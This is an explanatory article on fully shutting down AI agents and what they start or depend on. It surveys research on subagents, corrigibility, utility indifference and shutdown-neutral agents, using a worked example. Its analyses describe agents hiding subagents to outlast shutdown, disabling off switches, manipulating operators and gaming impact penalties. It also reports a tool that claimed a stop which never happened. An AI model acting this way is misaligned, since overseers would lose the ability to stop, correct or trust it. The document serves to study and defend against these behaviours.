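# Shutting down what an AI system has created and what it depends on

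## What can keep running after an AI system is switched off

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out. It can edit files, run code, send messages and start other programs. Switching off an agent usually ends one running program. Whatever the agent started, scheduled or wrote is separate from that program, and much of it can keep working. A second agent may still be searching the web for it, and a script it set up may still run every night. A full shutdown has to deal with an AI system's whole *chain*, which is everything the system has started or produced and everything it needs to run.

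*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces how law has provided for stopping machines, from escalators and railways to AI, and argues that agents are harder to stop because control over them is split among many actors. Perez had two language models from different companies code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was feasible but did not happen, what was missing was mostly the technical means in cases involving agents and legal authority in cases of informational or economic harm. Because the database collects harms, it probably holds few cases in which someone stopped a system early, so the 80 per cent figure does not apply to AI systems in general. A stop can also have to reach many agents. Some 700 took part when OpenAI agents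 under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Models, agents and the software around them

A language model on its own can only take in text and return probabilities for what comes next. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function with no side effects and no persistent state. Developers turned models into agents by adding software around them. By 2026, the common coding agents had a loop for taking actions, memory files that later sessions load, background tasks, schedules and the ability to start other agents.

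*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, calls the program that runs the loop a *harness*. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. A *tool* is a function that the harness lets the model call, such as a web search or a command line. To use an outside service, the agent normally needs a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent started or gave work to, although the word has stricter and looser uses.

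These parts are often in different places. The model may run on a provider's servers, where many customers' agents call it through a network address called the model *endpoint*. The harness may run on a laptop or a rented server. Closing the harness ends the loop, but the endpoint keeps serving other callers, and the credential stays valid until it expires or the issuing service cancels it.

### Why ending one process leaves others running

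An operating system treats each running program as a separate *process*. A process can start others, and ending the first does not end the rest by default. An *orphan* is a process or agent that keeps running after the one that started it has stopped. Unix-like systems assign an orphaned process to a new parent.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a coding agent is told to stop a background task. They ran three products in isolated containers and checked the list of processes directly instead of relying on the tools' reports. In all five runs, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its own list, but the process kept running. An operator who trusted the confirmation message would have no reason to check further. Codex CLI stopped its task precisely, by sending the usual keyboard interrupt to the terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes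 but had no tool for stopping them. The test included only five runs per product, and the results apply only to the versions tested, since a vendor could fix the fault with an update. The same fault can occur wherever a task number refers to a wrapper, a small program that launches the real one, because ending the wrapper may not end the program inside it.

In other systems, work survives by design. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness in which a permanent background program owns every session, for both main agents and subagents. Sessions continue after the user closes the window, so a task can run overnight. A session can also be inactive, meaning the harness has unloaded it from memory but can restore it from saved state. Messages from other agents wait in a queue until it returns. A list of running processes would not show an inactive session, so someone who checked only that list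 could wrongly conclude that the agent no longer exists.

Stopping an agent can even cause another program to start a task. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that does this when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Engineers use the same arrangement for good reasons, such as starting a backup server when the main one fails.

Work is harder to trace when an agent hands it to another agent on a different computer or in a different company, because no single operating system has a record of both. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers large groups of interacting agents, concludes that being able to interrupt each agent must be combined with reliable tracking of every process that the agent started or delegated elsewhere. That proposal assumes a shared, controlled environment in which tracking is possible.

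Long chains of this kind may still be uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding, where commercial agents already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Reid and colleagues also noted that agents working for different people in one organisation can meet through shared documents, calendars or code without anyone planning it.

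### The five kinds of thing in the chain

The chain contains agents, automatic jobs, permissions, artefacts and upstream dependencies. Each needs separate treatment because an action that stops one may not affect another.

Other agents are the most obvious thing that can keep running. For example, a research subagent can keep reading suppliers' websites after the planning agent that requested the research is switched off. It can still make new decisions, including whether to start another agent.

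An automatic job, such as a script that emails a sales summary every Monday, does the same thing each time without making decisions. It may not need a model at all. If it doesn't, it keeps running after the model is cut off, until someone cancels the schedule or stops the program that runs it.

Permissions can outlast every process that used them. If an agent holds a key to a company's cloud storage, the key still works after the agent has stopped, and any other program with a copy can use it. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that creates other agents should generally pass on only some of its permissions. This limits what a surviving subagent could do, but it does not revoke the subagent's permissions when the parent stops.

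An *artefact* is something an AI system produced that is not itself an agent, such as code, a memory file, a dataset or a trained model. For example, if an agent wrote a pricing formula into a shop's website, the website will apply it to every order whether or not the agent still exists. Lu points out that stored instructions and shared memory may also affect other agents after the original run is over.

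An *upstream dependency* is something an AI system needs to run, such as the model endpoint it calls or the account used to pay for its computing power. Removing a dependency can stop many agents at once, including agents nobody has listed, but it can also stop far too much. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

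Once an AI agent has sent an email or changed a record at another company, there may be nothing left to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in, and observe that people and other systems may already have acted on the component's output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for reverting its effects when necessary. Lu, however, cautions that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo an effect outside the evaluators' control. Halting an agent and reversing its effects are best treated as separate tasks, since an operator may manage to halt the agent and still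 be unable to reverse what it did.

### Shutdown when a system can copy itself

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked "what precisely does it mean to shut down an AI system" if the system can first send a copy of its source code to another AI system. They raised this as an open problem for one person controlling several AI systems, and proposed no research direction for solving it.

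Elsewhere in the same work they suggest one possible definition of shutdown, which is that the system is "no longer exerting control over the environment". Under this definition, shutdown has clearly failed if a copy is running and taking actions, even if the original machine is off. The definition is less helpful for a copy that sits unused on a disk. That copy controls nothing, so the system counts as shut down, yet anyone who starts the copy brings the system back. Code that the system wrote for somebody else is even harder to classify, because it affects the environment, though perhaps no longer as part of the system.

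Whether a copy of a present-day agent can keep running also depends on what it needs. The harness and its instructions may be small files that are easy to send, while the model stays on a provider's servers. The provider can refuse requests from a copy that calls the same endpoint with the same credential, but this does not stop a copy that uses a different credential or calls another company's model. A copy that includes the model needs only a suitable computer. Critch and Krueger warned that suspending activity and cutting the power might work on many simple systems and then fail on a powerful one that had already built and run copies of itself. Success in shutting down today's agents is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would work on such a system.

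### A worked example

A small example contains all five kinds of thing. Its permissions come from two *roots*, R1 and R2. A root is the person, team or account that an agent's permission to act ultimately comes from.

R1 starts P, a planning agent. P starts A, which does research, and B, which writes code. A delegates to S, a search agent that R2 also authorises, and S starts another agent, W. B sets up J, a script that runs every night and immediately if B's regular signal stops. B also delegates work to V, an agent at a partner company, and V starts X.

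The agents have also left artefacts. C is code that B wrote and that now runs in a payment service. M is a memory file that A wrote and S reads. F is a model trained on P's outputs.

P, A, B, S, W and V call model endpoint E. X uses another provider's model, and J and C don't use a model.

A *dependency graph* records these relations. Its nodes are agents, artefacts and services, and an arrow, or edge, runs from each node to whatever depends on it. A *delegation edge* shows that one party gave another permission to act. An *influence edge* shows that one node's output shaped another, whether or not either gave the other permission.

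| From | To | Kind of edge | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | P | Delegation | R1 starts and authorises P |
| P | A, B | Delegation | P starts both agents |
| A | S | Delegation | A gives S search work |
| R2 | S | Delegation | R2 separately authorises S |
| S | W | Delegation | S starts W |
| B | J | Delegation | B sets up the nightly script |
| B | J | Influence | B sends a regular signal; its loss starts J |
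| B | V | Delegation | B gives work to the partner's agent |
| V | X | Delegation | V starts X |
| B | C | Influence | B wrote the code |
| A | M | Influence | A wrote the memory file |
| M | S | Influence | S reads the memory file |
| P | F | Influence | F learned from P's outputs |
| E | P, A, B, S, W, V | Upstream dependency | Six agents call this endpoint |
| Another provider's model | X | Upstream dependency | X does not need E |

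The task is to withdraw R1's authority and stop what came from it. Ending only P's process would orphan A and B and leave everything below them in place. If the operator then ended B, the loss of B's signal would start J immediately, perhaps hours early.

Turning off E would take the model away from six agents at once, but it would also stop S and W, even if they were working for R2, which has withdrawn nothing. X would continue with its other provider, and the payment service would continue to run C. J might start at once here too, depending on how B produces its signal. If B's harness sends the signal on a timer without consulting the model, B would still appear alive to J even though it could no longer do any work.

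Cancelling only the permission R1 gave would not interrupt R2's work, provided that the services involved can tell the two roots apart. S would keep its valid permission from R2 and its access to M, so it could still use what A wrote there to answer R2's requests.

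## Deciding what belongs to the chain

Before shutting down everything an AI system has left behind, an operator has to decide what counts. "Everything the system has started or produced" is enough for a small case, but it doesn't settle whether to count an agent that also works for someone else, or a person who acted on the system's advice. Formal work often assumes this has already been decided. For example, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a variable for whether an AI system "and any subagents" have shut down, but doesn't define "subagent".

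### Four tests

Membership could rest on any of four tests:

- *Causal descent* covers anything that would not exist, or would be different, if the system had never run.
- *Delegated authority* covers anything that acts on permission the system passed on.
- *Continuing dependence* covers anything that would stop or change if the system stopped now.
- *Capacity to act* covers anything that can still produce a new effect, meaning a change outside itself that begins after the system stops.

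Suppose P, the planning agent in the worked example, is the system to shut down, and that P has also persuaded a purchasing manager to change suppliers. The tests then give these results:

| Node | Causal descent | Delegated authority | Continuing dependence | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (planner) | The system itself | Acts for R1 | The system itself | Yes, until it stops |
| R1, R2 (roots) | No | No | No | Yes |
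| A (research), B (coding) | Yes | Yes | Only for new instructions | Yes |
| S (search) | Partly: A gave it work | Partly: R2 also authorises it | No | Yes |
| W (started by S) | Depends on whose work it does | Depends on whose work it does | No | Yes |
| J (nightly script) | Yes | Yes | No, but losing B starts it | Yes |
| V (partner's agent) | Yes, for B's work | Yes, for B's work | No | Yes |
| X (started by V) | Yes, through V | Yes, through V | No | Yes |
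| C (payment code) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| M (memory file) | Yes | No | No | Only when S reads it |
| F (trained model) | Yes | No | No | Only when someone runs it |
| E, the other provider's model | No | No | No | Yes, for any caller |
| The manager | Yes, for this decision | No | No | Yes |

Capacity to act cannot define the chain by itself, because it would include R2, E and every other working program in the world. It is useful for deciding what to do about things another test has already identified.

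The test of continuing dependence picks out nearly the opposite of what an operator needs to find. Anything that stops along with P needs no further action, so the operator has to deal with whatever keeps running. The test does help predict the side effects of a stop, such as J starting when B's signal ends.

### Where the tests disagree

S only partly passes the tests of causal descent and delegated authority, because it also works for R2. Here it is better to classify S's tasks and permissions separately than to classify S as a whole. A's task and R1's permission belong to the chain, but R2's task and permission do not.

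An operator who looked only at permissions would miss C. The payment service runs C under its own authority, so cancelling everything that R1 authorised would leave it in place. Tracing delegated authority can also miss agents, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a system may have technical access beyond what anyone authorised. If B had found an old key and used it to start another agent, that agent would hold no permission leading back to R1, even though B started it.

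F may have picked up some of P's traits from the outputs it was trained on, and ending P does not change F. F can act only while someone is running it, so its place in the table could change overnight even if F itself stays the same.

The four tests give almost the same answers for the manager as for C. P influenced the decision, gave no permission, and isn't needed for the manager to act on it. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe this route, in which a system without formal authority may influence a person who has it. But an operator may switch off C and not the manager. The tests don't capture that difference because it concerns what the operator has a right to do. So deciding that something belongs to the chain doesn't settle whether anyone should stop it.

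### Armstrong's argument that subagents resist definition

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) that subagents are the main difficulty in turning an AI off. He thought an AI would have reason to create them under almost any goal, since a subagent need not obey the limits on its maker. For example, an AI allowed only a certain number of computer cycles could use some of them to build a second AI with no such limit.

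Any rule about subagents has to define them, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. An employee carries out someone else's plans, and so might a person manipulated by an AI. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. An idea that spreads through a population might turn everyone who holds it into a subagent of whoever released it. He also asked about corporations and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that communicate occasionally.

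Armstrong's best candidate definition was that subagents are "reactive intelligences with planning abilities". Such an agent responds to events in pursuit of a goal. If a meteor were heading for Earth, a capable agent would divert it, so the meteor would change the future very little instead of a great deal. In principle, an observer could detect the agent from this reduced effect. But an AI that knew the definition could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. Armstrong also imagined an asteroid carrying an alien agent that would take over the solar system only if it found no subagent on Earth. The future would then change most when there was no subagent, and the test would give the wrong answer.

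In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong argued more generally that any imperfect definition gives an AI an incentive to build a subagent that falls just outside it. In his example, a rule requires that an AI's influence end when the AI does. The AI could build powerful subagents that undo their own work if anyone destroys the AI. These subagents would satisfy the rule, but nothing would limit them while the AI ran. An operator who then stopped the AI would trigger widespread reversals.

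The same essay tries information processing as a graded criterion. An AI's goal is to get a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. Shortly after the AI goes to sleep, someone will announce the right door. The AI can leave behind a robot that picks a door at random, with a 1 per cent chance of success, or one that listens to the announcement and always succeeds. The gap between 1 and 100 per cent measures how much the robot's information processing contributes.

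Armstrong then adds a human guard. The robot could kill the guard with a neutron bomb without looking, aim a cannon, or talk its way past. Each method needs more information processing than the one before. Armstrong expected the criterion to fail without some further idea. The guard example suggests one reason it would work badly for a shutdown, since the bomb takes the least processing and does the most harm. Similarly, J and C make no decisions, but an operator still has to deal with both.

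A later essay, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), examines a penalty meant to stop an AI from gaining too much power. In a simple grid world, the AI loses points if it becomes better able to reach a red button. It avoids the penalty by building a robot and sending it close to the button, because the penalty counts only what the AI itself could do. Counting the robot's abilities would mean identifying it as a subagent, but the robot might be a mindless machine that rolls in a straight line. Armstrong asks how it would then differ from a boulder, since both follow a fixed path, whether set by programming or momentum.

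The trick works only if the AI gives up control. If the AI could order the robot south and the robot obeyed, the robot's reach would count as the AI's own. So a test based on the maker's control would miss any creation the maker has given up control of.

### Whether a shutdown needs a definition of an agent

Armstrong wanted a rule that would hold against an AI searching for gaps in it. An operator shutting down present-day agents usually has an easier job, because the things to be classified already exist and the operator can examine them one at a time and correct mistakes. For Armstrong's pile of rocks, the operator would only need to find out whether the water is computing anything that reaches the outside world, and who can turn it off.

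Formal definitions of agency also don't sort systems the way a shutdown needs to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known. For the same reason, a policy that has finished training is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. By this definition J isn't an agent, and F probably isn't one if nobody is still training it, but either could do damage.

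*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a rival account, in which a machine counts as an agent if it can be consistently interpreted as making decisions with incomplete information, regardless of how it came to exist. Even a machine with no outputs can qualify, although its "actions" then exist only in the interpretation. Such a machine could be an agent without needing to be shut down.

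Researchers also dispute whether the question has a single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) consider four usual conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of them requires a prior choice that the system itself does not settle. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of perspective, and proposes that only systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing can be agents. An operator does not need to settle this dispute, because J will run tonight whichever side is right.

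Armstrong himself suggested limiting what subagents can influence instead of forbidding them to exist, though he warned that any gap in the definition of influence would leave dangerous subagents in place. *Agents detecting agents* takes this focus on influence further. In its thought experiment, an agent expanding through space finds hidden agents because they interfere with its plans. A hidden agent escapes detection if it withdraws so far that it has no visible effect.

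Judging capacity to act by watching for activity has a similar weakness. One of the subagents in Armstrong's grid world has instructions to do nothing for two turns and then whatever it pleases. An observer who checked during those two turns would take it for a harmless object. J, too, is idle for most of the day. The operator therefore needs to check what a thing could do, including the credentials it holds, the events that would start it and the messages waiting for it. This is feasible for ordinary software, but an AI system that was hiding its creations could disguise each of those signs, and the operator would then face Armstrong's problem in full.

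### Copies, messages and shared work

Because a system can be copied, we need to define "the system." P could mean the running process, the files it started from, or the model it calls. If P is the process, a copy that P made of itself descends from it, but a second planner that R1 started from the same files does not, even if the two behave identically. R1's authority covers both, so an operator withdrawing that authority should list both. If P meant the model behind E, the chain would include the agents of every customer who uses that model.

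Critch and Krueger count AI systems by what they call operational separation. Separate systems run on separate physical or virtual machines, and far more information flows within each system than between them. Two copies of P on two servers would count as two systems. This helps an operator count what to stop, but it doesn't show how the copies came to exist. A copy can also be incomplete. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising how an agent reasons as part of its own environment, treats an agent as a physical system made of modifiable parts. A second agent might hold P's memory and instructions but call a different model. It could finish P's work, so an operator should trace it whether or not it counts as a copy.

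A message to another AI system may contain a request, some information, or enough instructions to carry on the work. If A asks S to search and S accepts, A has delegated work. If A tells another team's agent that a supplier is unreliable, A has only influenced that agent. A message is harder to classify if P uses it to ask that agent to restart the project should P stop responding. The agent has permissions from its own root, so P has delegated no authority, but the agent could bring the whole project back. Stopping the agent would be excessive, because its owner can remove the part that belongs to the chain by deleting the request and telling the agent to ignore any further copies.

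People and AI systems often produce an artefact together. Engineers may have rewritten half of C since B first wrote it, and F may have learned from many sources besides P. The size of a contribution is a poor guide to its importance, since one line of code can send money to the wrong account. C descends from B as long as any of B's work remains in it. The engineers' work does change who is responsible. If they reviewed B's code and chose to keep it, that code already has an owner who can answer for it.

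### Where to stop tracing

Causal descent has no natural end. The manager changes suppliers, the new supplier hires staff, and the staff do things they would not otherwise have done. *Agency in Physics* (2020) gives a general reason, which is that physical links connect everything that happens, and calling something an agent leaves some of those links out. Describing the change of supplier as the manager's decision may be fair, but it is a choice to leave out what P told the manager.

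A practical rule is to stop tracing a branch at the point where someone with separate authority has made a decision knowing where the material came from, provided the system has left no process, permission or scheduled action beyond that point. Distance alone is not a reason to stop, because X is four delegations away from R1 and can still act. Nor is a change of ownership, because V belongs to another company but is still doing B's work.

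If P gave the manager accurate information and the manager knew its source, tracing ends with the manager. If P misled the manager, the operator should explain what was wrong so that the manager can decide again. The operator doesn't have to trace the decision's effects to the supplier's new staff, although the company may need to repair some harm there.

### A wide or a narrow boundary

The first reason to draw a wide boundary is the risk of *under-revocation*, which means missing something that should have been stopped. Whatever the operator misses keeps acting, probably with nobody watching it, and may restart things the operator did stop. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between stopping a component and stopping the whole process also supports a wide boundary, because they count institutions and human operators among the parts.

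A narrow boundary guards against *over-revocation*, which means stopping something that should have kept running. R2 has done nothing to justify cutting off its use of S, and a company that can't take payments because C is off may suffer more than it would have if C had stayed on. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may be reluctant to switch off a service people rely on, even when it has the legal authority and physical access to do so. A wide boundary makes that reluctance more likely because each shutdown would break more. A wide boundary also takes time to investigate, and agents keep running in the meantime.

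These arguments concern different decisions, so the operator can use two boundaries. Listing something by mistake usually leads to one unnecessary check, while stopping it by mistake can interrupt somebody's work. It therefore makes sense to list widely, up to the point where tracing ends, and to stop only what passes a stricter test. The main exception is an emergency in which dangerous agents are multiplying faster than anyone can check them, when stopping too much may be the smaller harm. A law or contract may also require a shutdown to cover certain things.

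### Stop, hand over, or record and repair

The operator begins with everything connected to the system by causal descent or delegated authority. If a thing cannot produce new effects unless somebody uses it, the operator records it and repairs any damage. If it can act on its own, the operator finds out whether someone with separate authority needs it and will take responsibility for it. If so, that person becomes its owner; otherwise, the operator stops it.

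| Action | In the example | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | P, A, B, J, V, X | End each process or schedule and cancel R1's permission; the partner company has to stop V and X |
| Hand to a new owner | S, W, C | R2 keeps S and W for its own work only; the payment team reviews C and adopts or replaces it |
| Record and repair | M, F, the manager's decision | Correct errors in M, note that F learned from P, and tell the manager about any false information |

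A handover requires more than recording a new owner. Critch and Krueger treat handover as the general form of shutdown, because simply ceasing to control a car or an aircraft could kill people. They suggest that a safe shutdown might mean reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. For C, the payment team would need to understand the code, know that B wrote it and be able to switch it off. The team should also run C with the team's own credentials, so that nothing breaks when the operator cancels R1's.

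Some cases remain unsettled. If nobody recorded why S started W, the operator can't tell whether W is working for R1 or R2. If a sales team relies on J's output, it might make sense to give J a new owner, but the operator would have to remove its trigger first. If a company already sells a product built on F, it may be willing to own F but unable to tell what in F came from P.

Armstrong's thousand pieces of communicating code are harder still. Each piece might be unable to do anything alone, so an operator who examined them one at a time would record them all without stopping any. Together they could still carry out a plan, but the operator would not think to test them as a group without knowing they were connected.

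## Building agents whose creations stop with them

An operator would have far less to trace after a shutdown if the agent had left nothing running. Developers can try to build agents that have no reason to leave subagents running. They can also limit what an agent can start, whatever its reasons.

### The requirement on created systems

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. A corrigible agent must preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down as it builds new subsystems or changes itself, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

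An agent that only pursues its goal has a reason to break this requirement. Suppose a finished project is worth 10 points to P, the planning agent in the worked example, and there is a 0.5 chance of a shutdown before P finishes. Without a subagent, P's expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. P can give up 1 point to build a subagent that will finish the project if P can't. The project is then finished either way, so P's expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. P therefore builds the subagent, even though P's goal doesn't include survival.

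The subagent is worth building only because it outlasts P. If the same shutdown stopped both, P would have given up 1 for nothing and could expect only 4. But the subagent doesn't have to be reliable. If its chance of finishing the project after P stops is *s*, it adds 0.5 × *s* × 10 to what P can expect, which is more than the 1 that P gives up whenever *s* is above 0.2.

Soares and colleagues reject simply penalizing an AI system for building an agent without an off switch. They argue that the system would still gain from the forbidden result and, as Armstrong also warned, would have reason to look for a way around the penalty's wording.

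### Compensating an agent for being shut down

Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which aims to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The agent has a normal score, U_N, and a shutdown score, U_S, which rewards stopping properly. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensation *f* that depends on *a*, the action it took beforehand:

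*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | button not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | button pressed, *a*]

E is the expected value. Whatever the agent did earlier, the compensation makes its expected score the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it plans as though nobody will. In the example, P would compare a score of 10 without the spare subagent to 9 with it, so it would not build the subagent.

But agents also start helpers for ordinary reasons, and the method fails in those cases. Suppose P can't do the project without a helper, and P loses 0.1 points by fitting the helper with an off switch. The shutdown score drops by 1,000 points if the helper keeps running after a shutdown.

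| Helper | Normal score | Shutdown score | Compensation | Total if someone presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With off switch | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Without off switch | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

P does better without the switch in both cases, because the compensation cancels the penalty. A larger penalty would only produce a larger compensation. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that such an agent will not give up anything, however small, to keep its creations stoppable. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site.

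The failure also shows that the requirement doesn't specify how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its creations stoppable. Without a limit, the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a similar gap in an agent that makes petrol cars. The agent's shutdown score counts only finished cars, so it has no incentive to put a stop function in a subagent that makes only engines. The paper relies instead on the likelihood that a capable agent will want some control over its subagents anyway, because being able to stop and redirect them usually lets it achieve more. That may be true while the agent is running, but control that only P can use doesn't help an operator who has just switched P off. P would also have a reason to give the spare subagent enough independence to finish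 alone.

### Carey and Everitt's model

Carey and Everitt's model separates an agent's decision to obey from whether everything actually stops. It has five variables, each of which can affect the ones after it:

| Variable | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The agent's decisions before any request | P starts A and B |
| H | The human's request, where 0 means "shut down" | R1 tells P to stop |
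| D2 | The agent's response | P ends its own process |
| S | Whether the system and any subagents have shut down, where 0 means they have | Not 0, because A and B are still running |
| U | How good the outcome is for the human | Depends on what A and B do next |

If S covered only P, this would count as a successful shutdown. Carey and Everitt include subagents so that the model can represent an agent that obeys at D2 after making a full shutdown impossible at D1. The separation also allows for the opposite case, in which somebody shuts the agent down regardless of its response.

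They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests a shutdown, S is certain to be 0.
- *Vigilance*: the agent's behaviour leaves the human able and willing to request a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better than continuing.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

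Caution prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a well-informed person would never want to stop it. P might otherwise do this by moving the company's only customer records into a system that only P can run.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent leaves the human no worse off in expectation than the baseline does. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together keep the human in control. This means that if the human's wishes changed and they acted on the new ones, the outcome would still be at least as good as an immediate shutdown, provided that the change did not make them less vigilant.

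These guarantees hold only on average, so a particular run can still go badly. They also allow some manipulation. An agent might manipulate people into giving it more computing power while it cures cancer, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person would let it continue. The guarantees depend on the person as well as the agent, because the same agent could be shutdown instructable with an attentive supervisor but not with a careless one.

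The model doesn't define "subagents", so S might count only agents. P could then satisfy obedience while J and C continued. Carey and Everitt say that defining shutdown needs more work, especially for a system that has passed its work to other agents.

They then ask which training goals would produce such an agent. Utility indifference can fail, for the reason given in the helper example. *Causal indifference* scores a plan in two imagined worlds, one where the human has requested a shutdown and one where the human hasn't, and ignores any effect the agent has on which world comes about. Adding the normal and shutdown scores from the table above gives 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 for the helper with a switch and 10 − 1,000 = −990 for the helper without one, so P now installs the switch.

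This result assumes that a fully obedient plan exists and that the agent's lack of interest in influencing the shutdown request is enough to keep the human vigilant. The second assumption can fail. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a causally indifferent agent manipulates the operator because doing so earns a small reward in itself, and the operator then sometimes fails to request a shutdown they would have wanted.

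Carey and Everitt also propose making the three conditions strict constraints on the agent, whatever else it pursues. This guarantees the conditions by design, but vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the human. A developer who could specify that would have much less need for a shutdown request.

Tests can easily miss what an agent did at D1. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, measures whether an agent complies after receiving a shutdown request. It acknowledges as a limitation that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. For the same reason, such a test could miss a subagent built before the request, unless the test also checked what was still running afterwards.

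### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem ordinary will often interfere with the button. His definition is deliberately narrower than corrigibility and leaves out the requirement on newly created agents.

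Thornley has since proposed training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*. A trajectory is the sequence of situations an agent encounters and actions it takes, and its length is how long the agent runs before shutdown. Such an agent can prefer one five-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a five-hour trajectory and a ten-hour one, and picks at random when those are its only two options.

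An agent in the real world rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley argues that a competent agent of this kind would be *neutral*, meaning it would never give up value to make one length more likely than another. Suppose P could disable its off switch by giving up 1 unit of value, cutting the chance of a shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1. A plain goal-maximiser would do it, because 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Disabling the switch leaves P with −1 instead of 0 if a shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 10 if P finishes. Because disabling the switch is worse for both lengths, a neutral P would not do it.

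A neutral agent might still create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley concedes that preventing this is hard, but gives two reasons to think the danger is limited. First, the easiest agent to make is an exact copy, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable agent that isn't neutral, the original would probably need to set up a training process, which people could watch for, and would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown, so it won't make sacrifices to create subagents secretly for that purpose, and people are therefore likely to notice them.

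Both reasons weaken if the goal can still advance after the agent has stopped. Consider the spare subagent again, with the results separated by length:

| Choice | P stops early | P finishes | Expected value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subagent | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Subagent, if P values what happens after it stops | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Subagent, if P values only what happens before it stops | −1 | 9 | 4 |

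A neutral agent treats its chance of shutdown as something it cannot affect. Building the subagent doesn't change how long P runs, so neutrality doesn't rule out building it. If P values later results, it makes the same calculation as the plain goal-maximiser and builds the subagent.

The argument about secrecy fails in the same case. Suppose the operator would find and stop an openly built subagent four times out of five. The subagent then has only a 0.2 chance of finishing the project, so building it is worth 5, the same as not building it. If P can hide the subagent completely by giving up another 0.5, P's expected value rises to 8.5. Hiding the subagent lengthens its life without changing P's, so a neutral P would hide it.

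A developer could train P to value only what happens before it stops. P would then have no reason to build the spare subagent, but it would also have no reason to leave clear notes for whoever takes over, or to test code that will run after it stops. The developer could instead measure a trajectory's length by when the last subagent stops. Neutrality would then cover subagents, but the developer would have to define "subagent".

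The argument about copies fits present-day agents poorly. Without copying itself or training anything, P could start a subagent with different preferences by calling another provider's model, as V did when it started X. B's script J has no preferences. An exact copy of P would accept a shutdown, but somebody would still have to find it and send it the request.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. He examines experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to be neutral while collecting coins in small grid worlds. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game when that lets it collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent extends it only half the time, however many coins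 it could reach with the extra moves.

Cullen and colleagues reported that their agents were nearly as useful as possible. Thorstad points out that they compared each agent's result with the best possible result for the length of game it actually had, so an agent that ended the game early could get a full score by collecting the few coins within reach. He compares this to a person who reasons that they would be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which the expected number of coins measures better.

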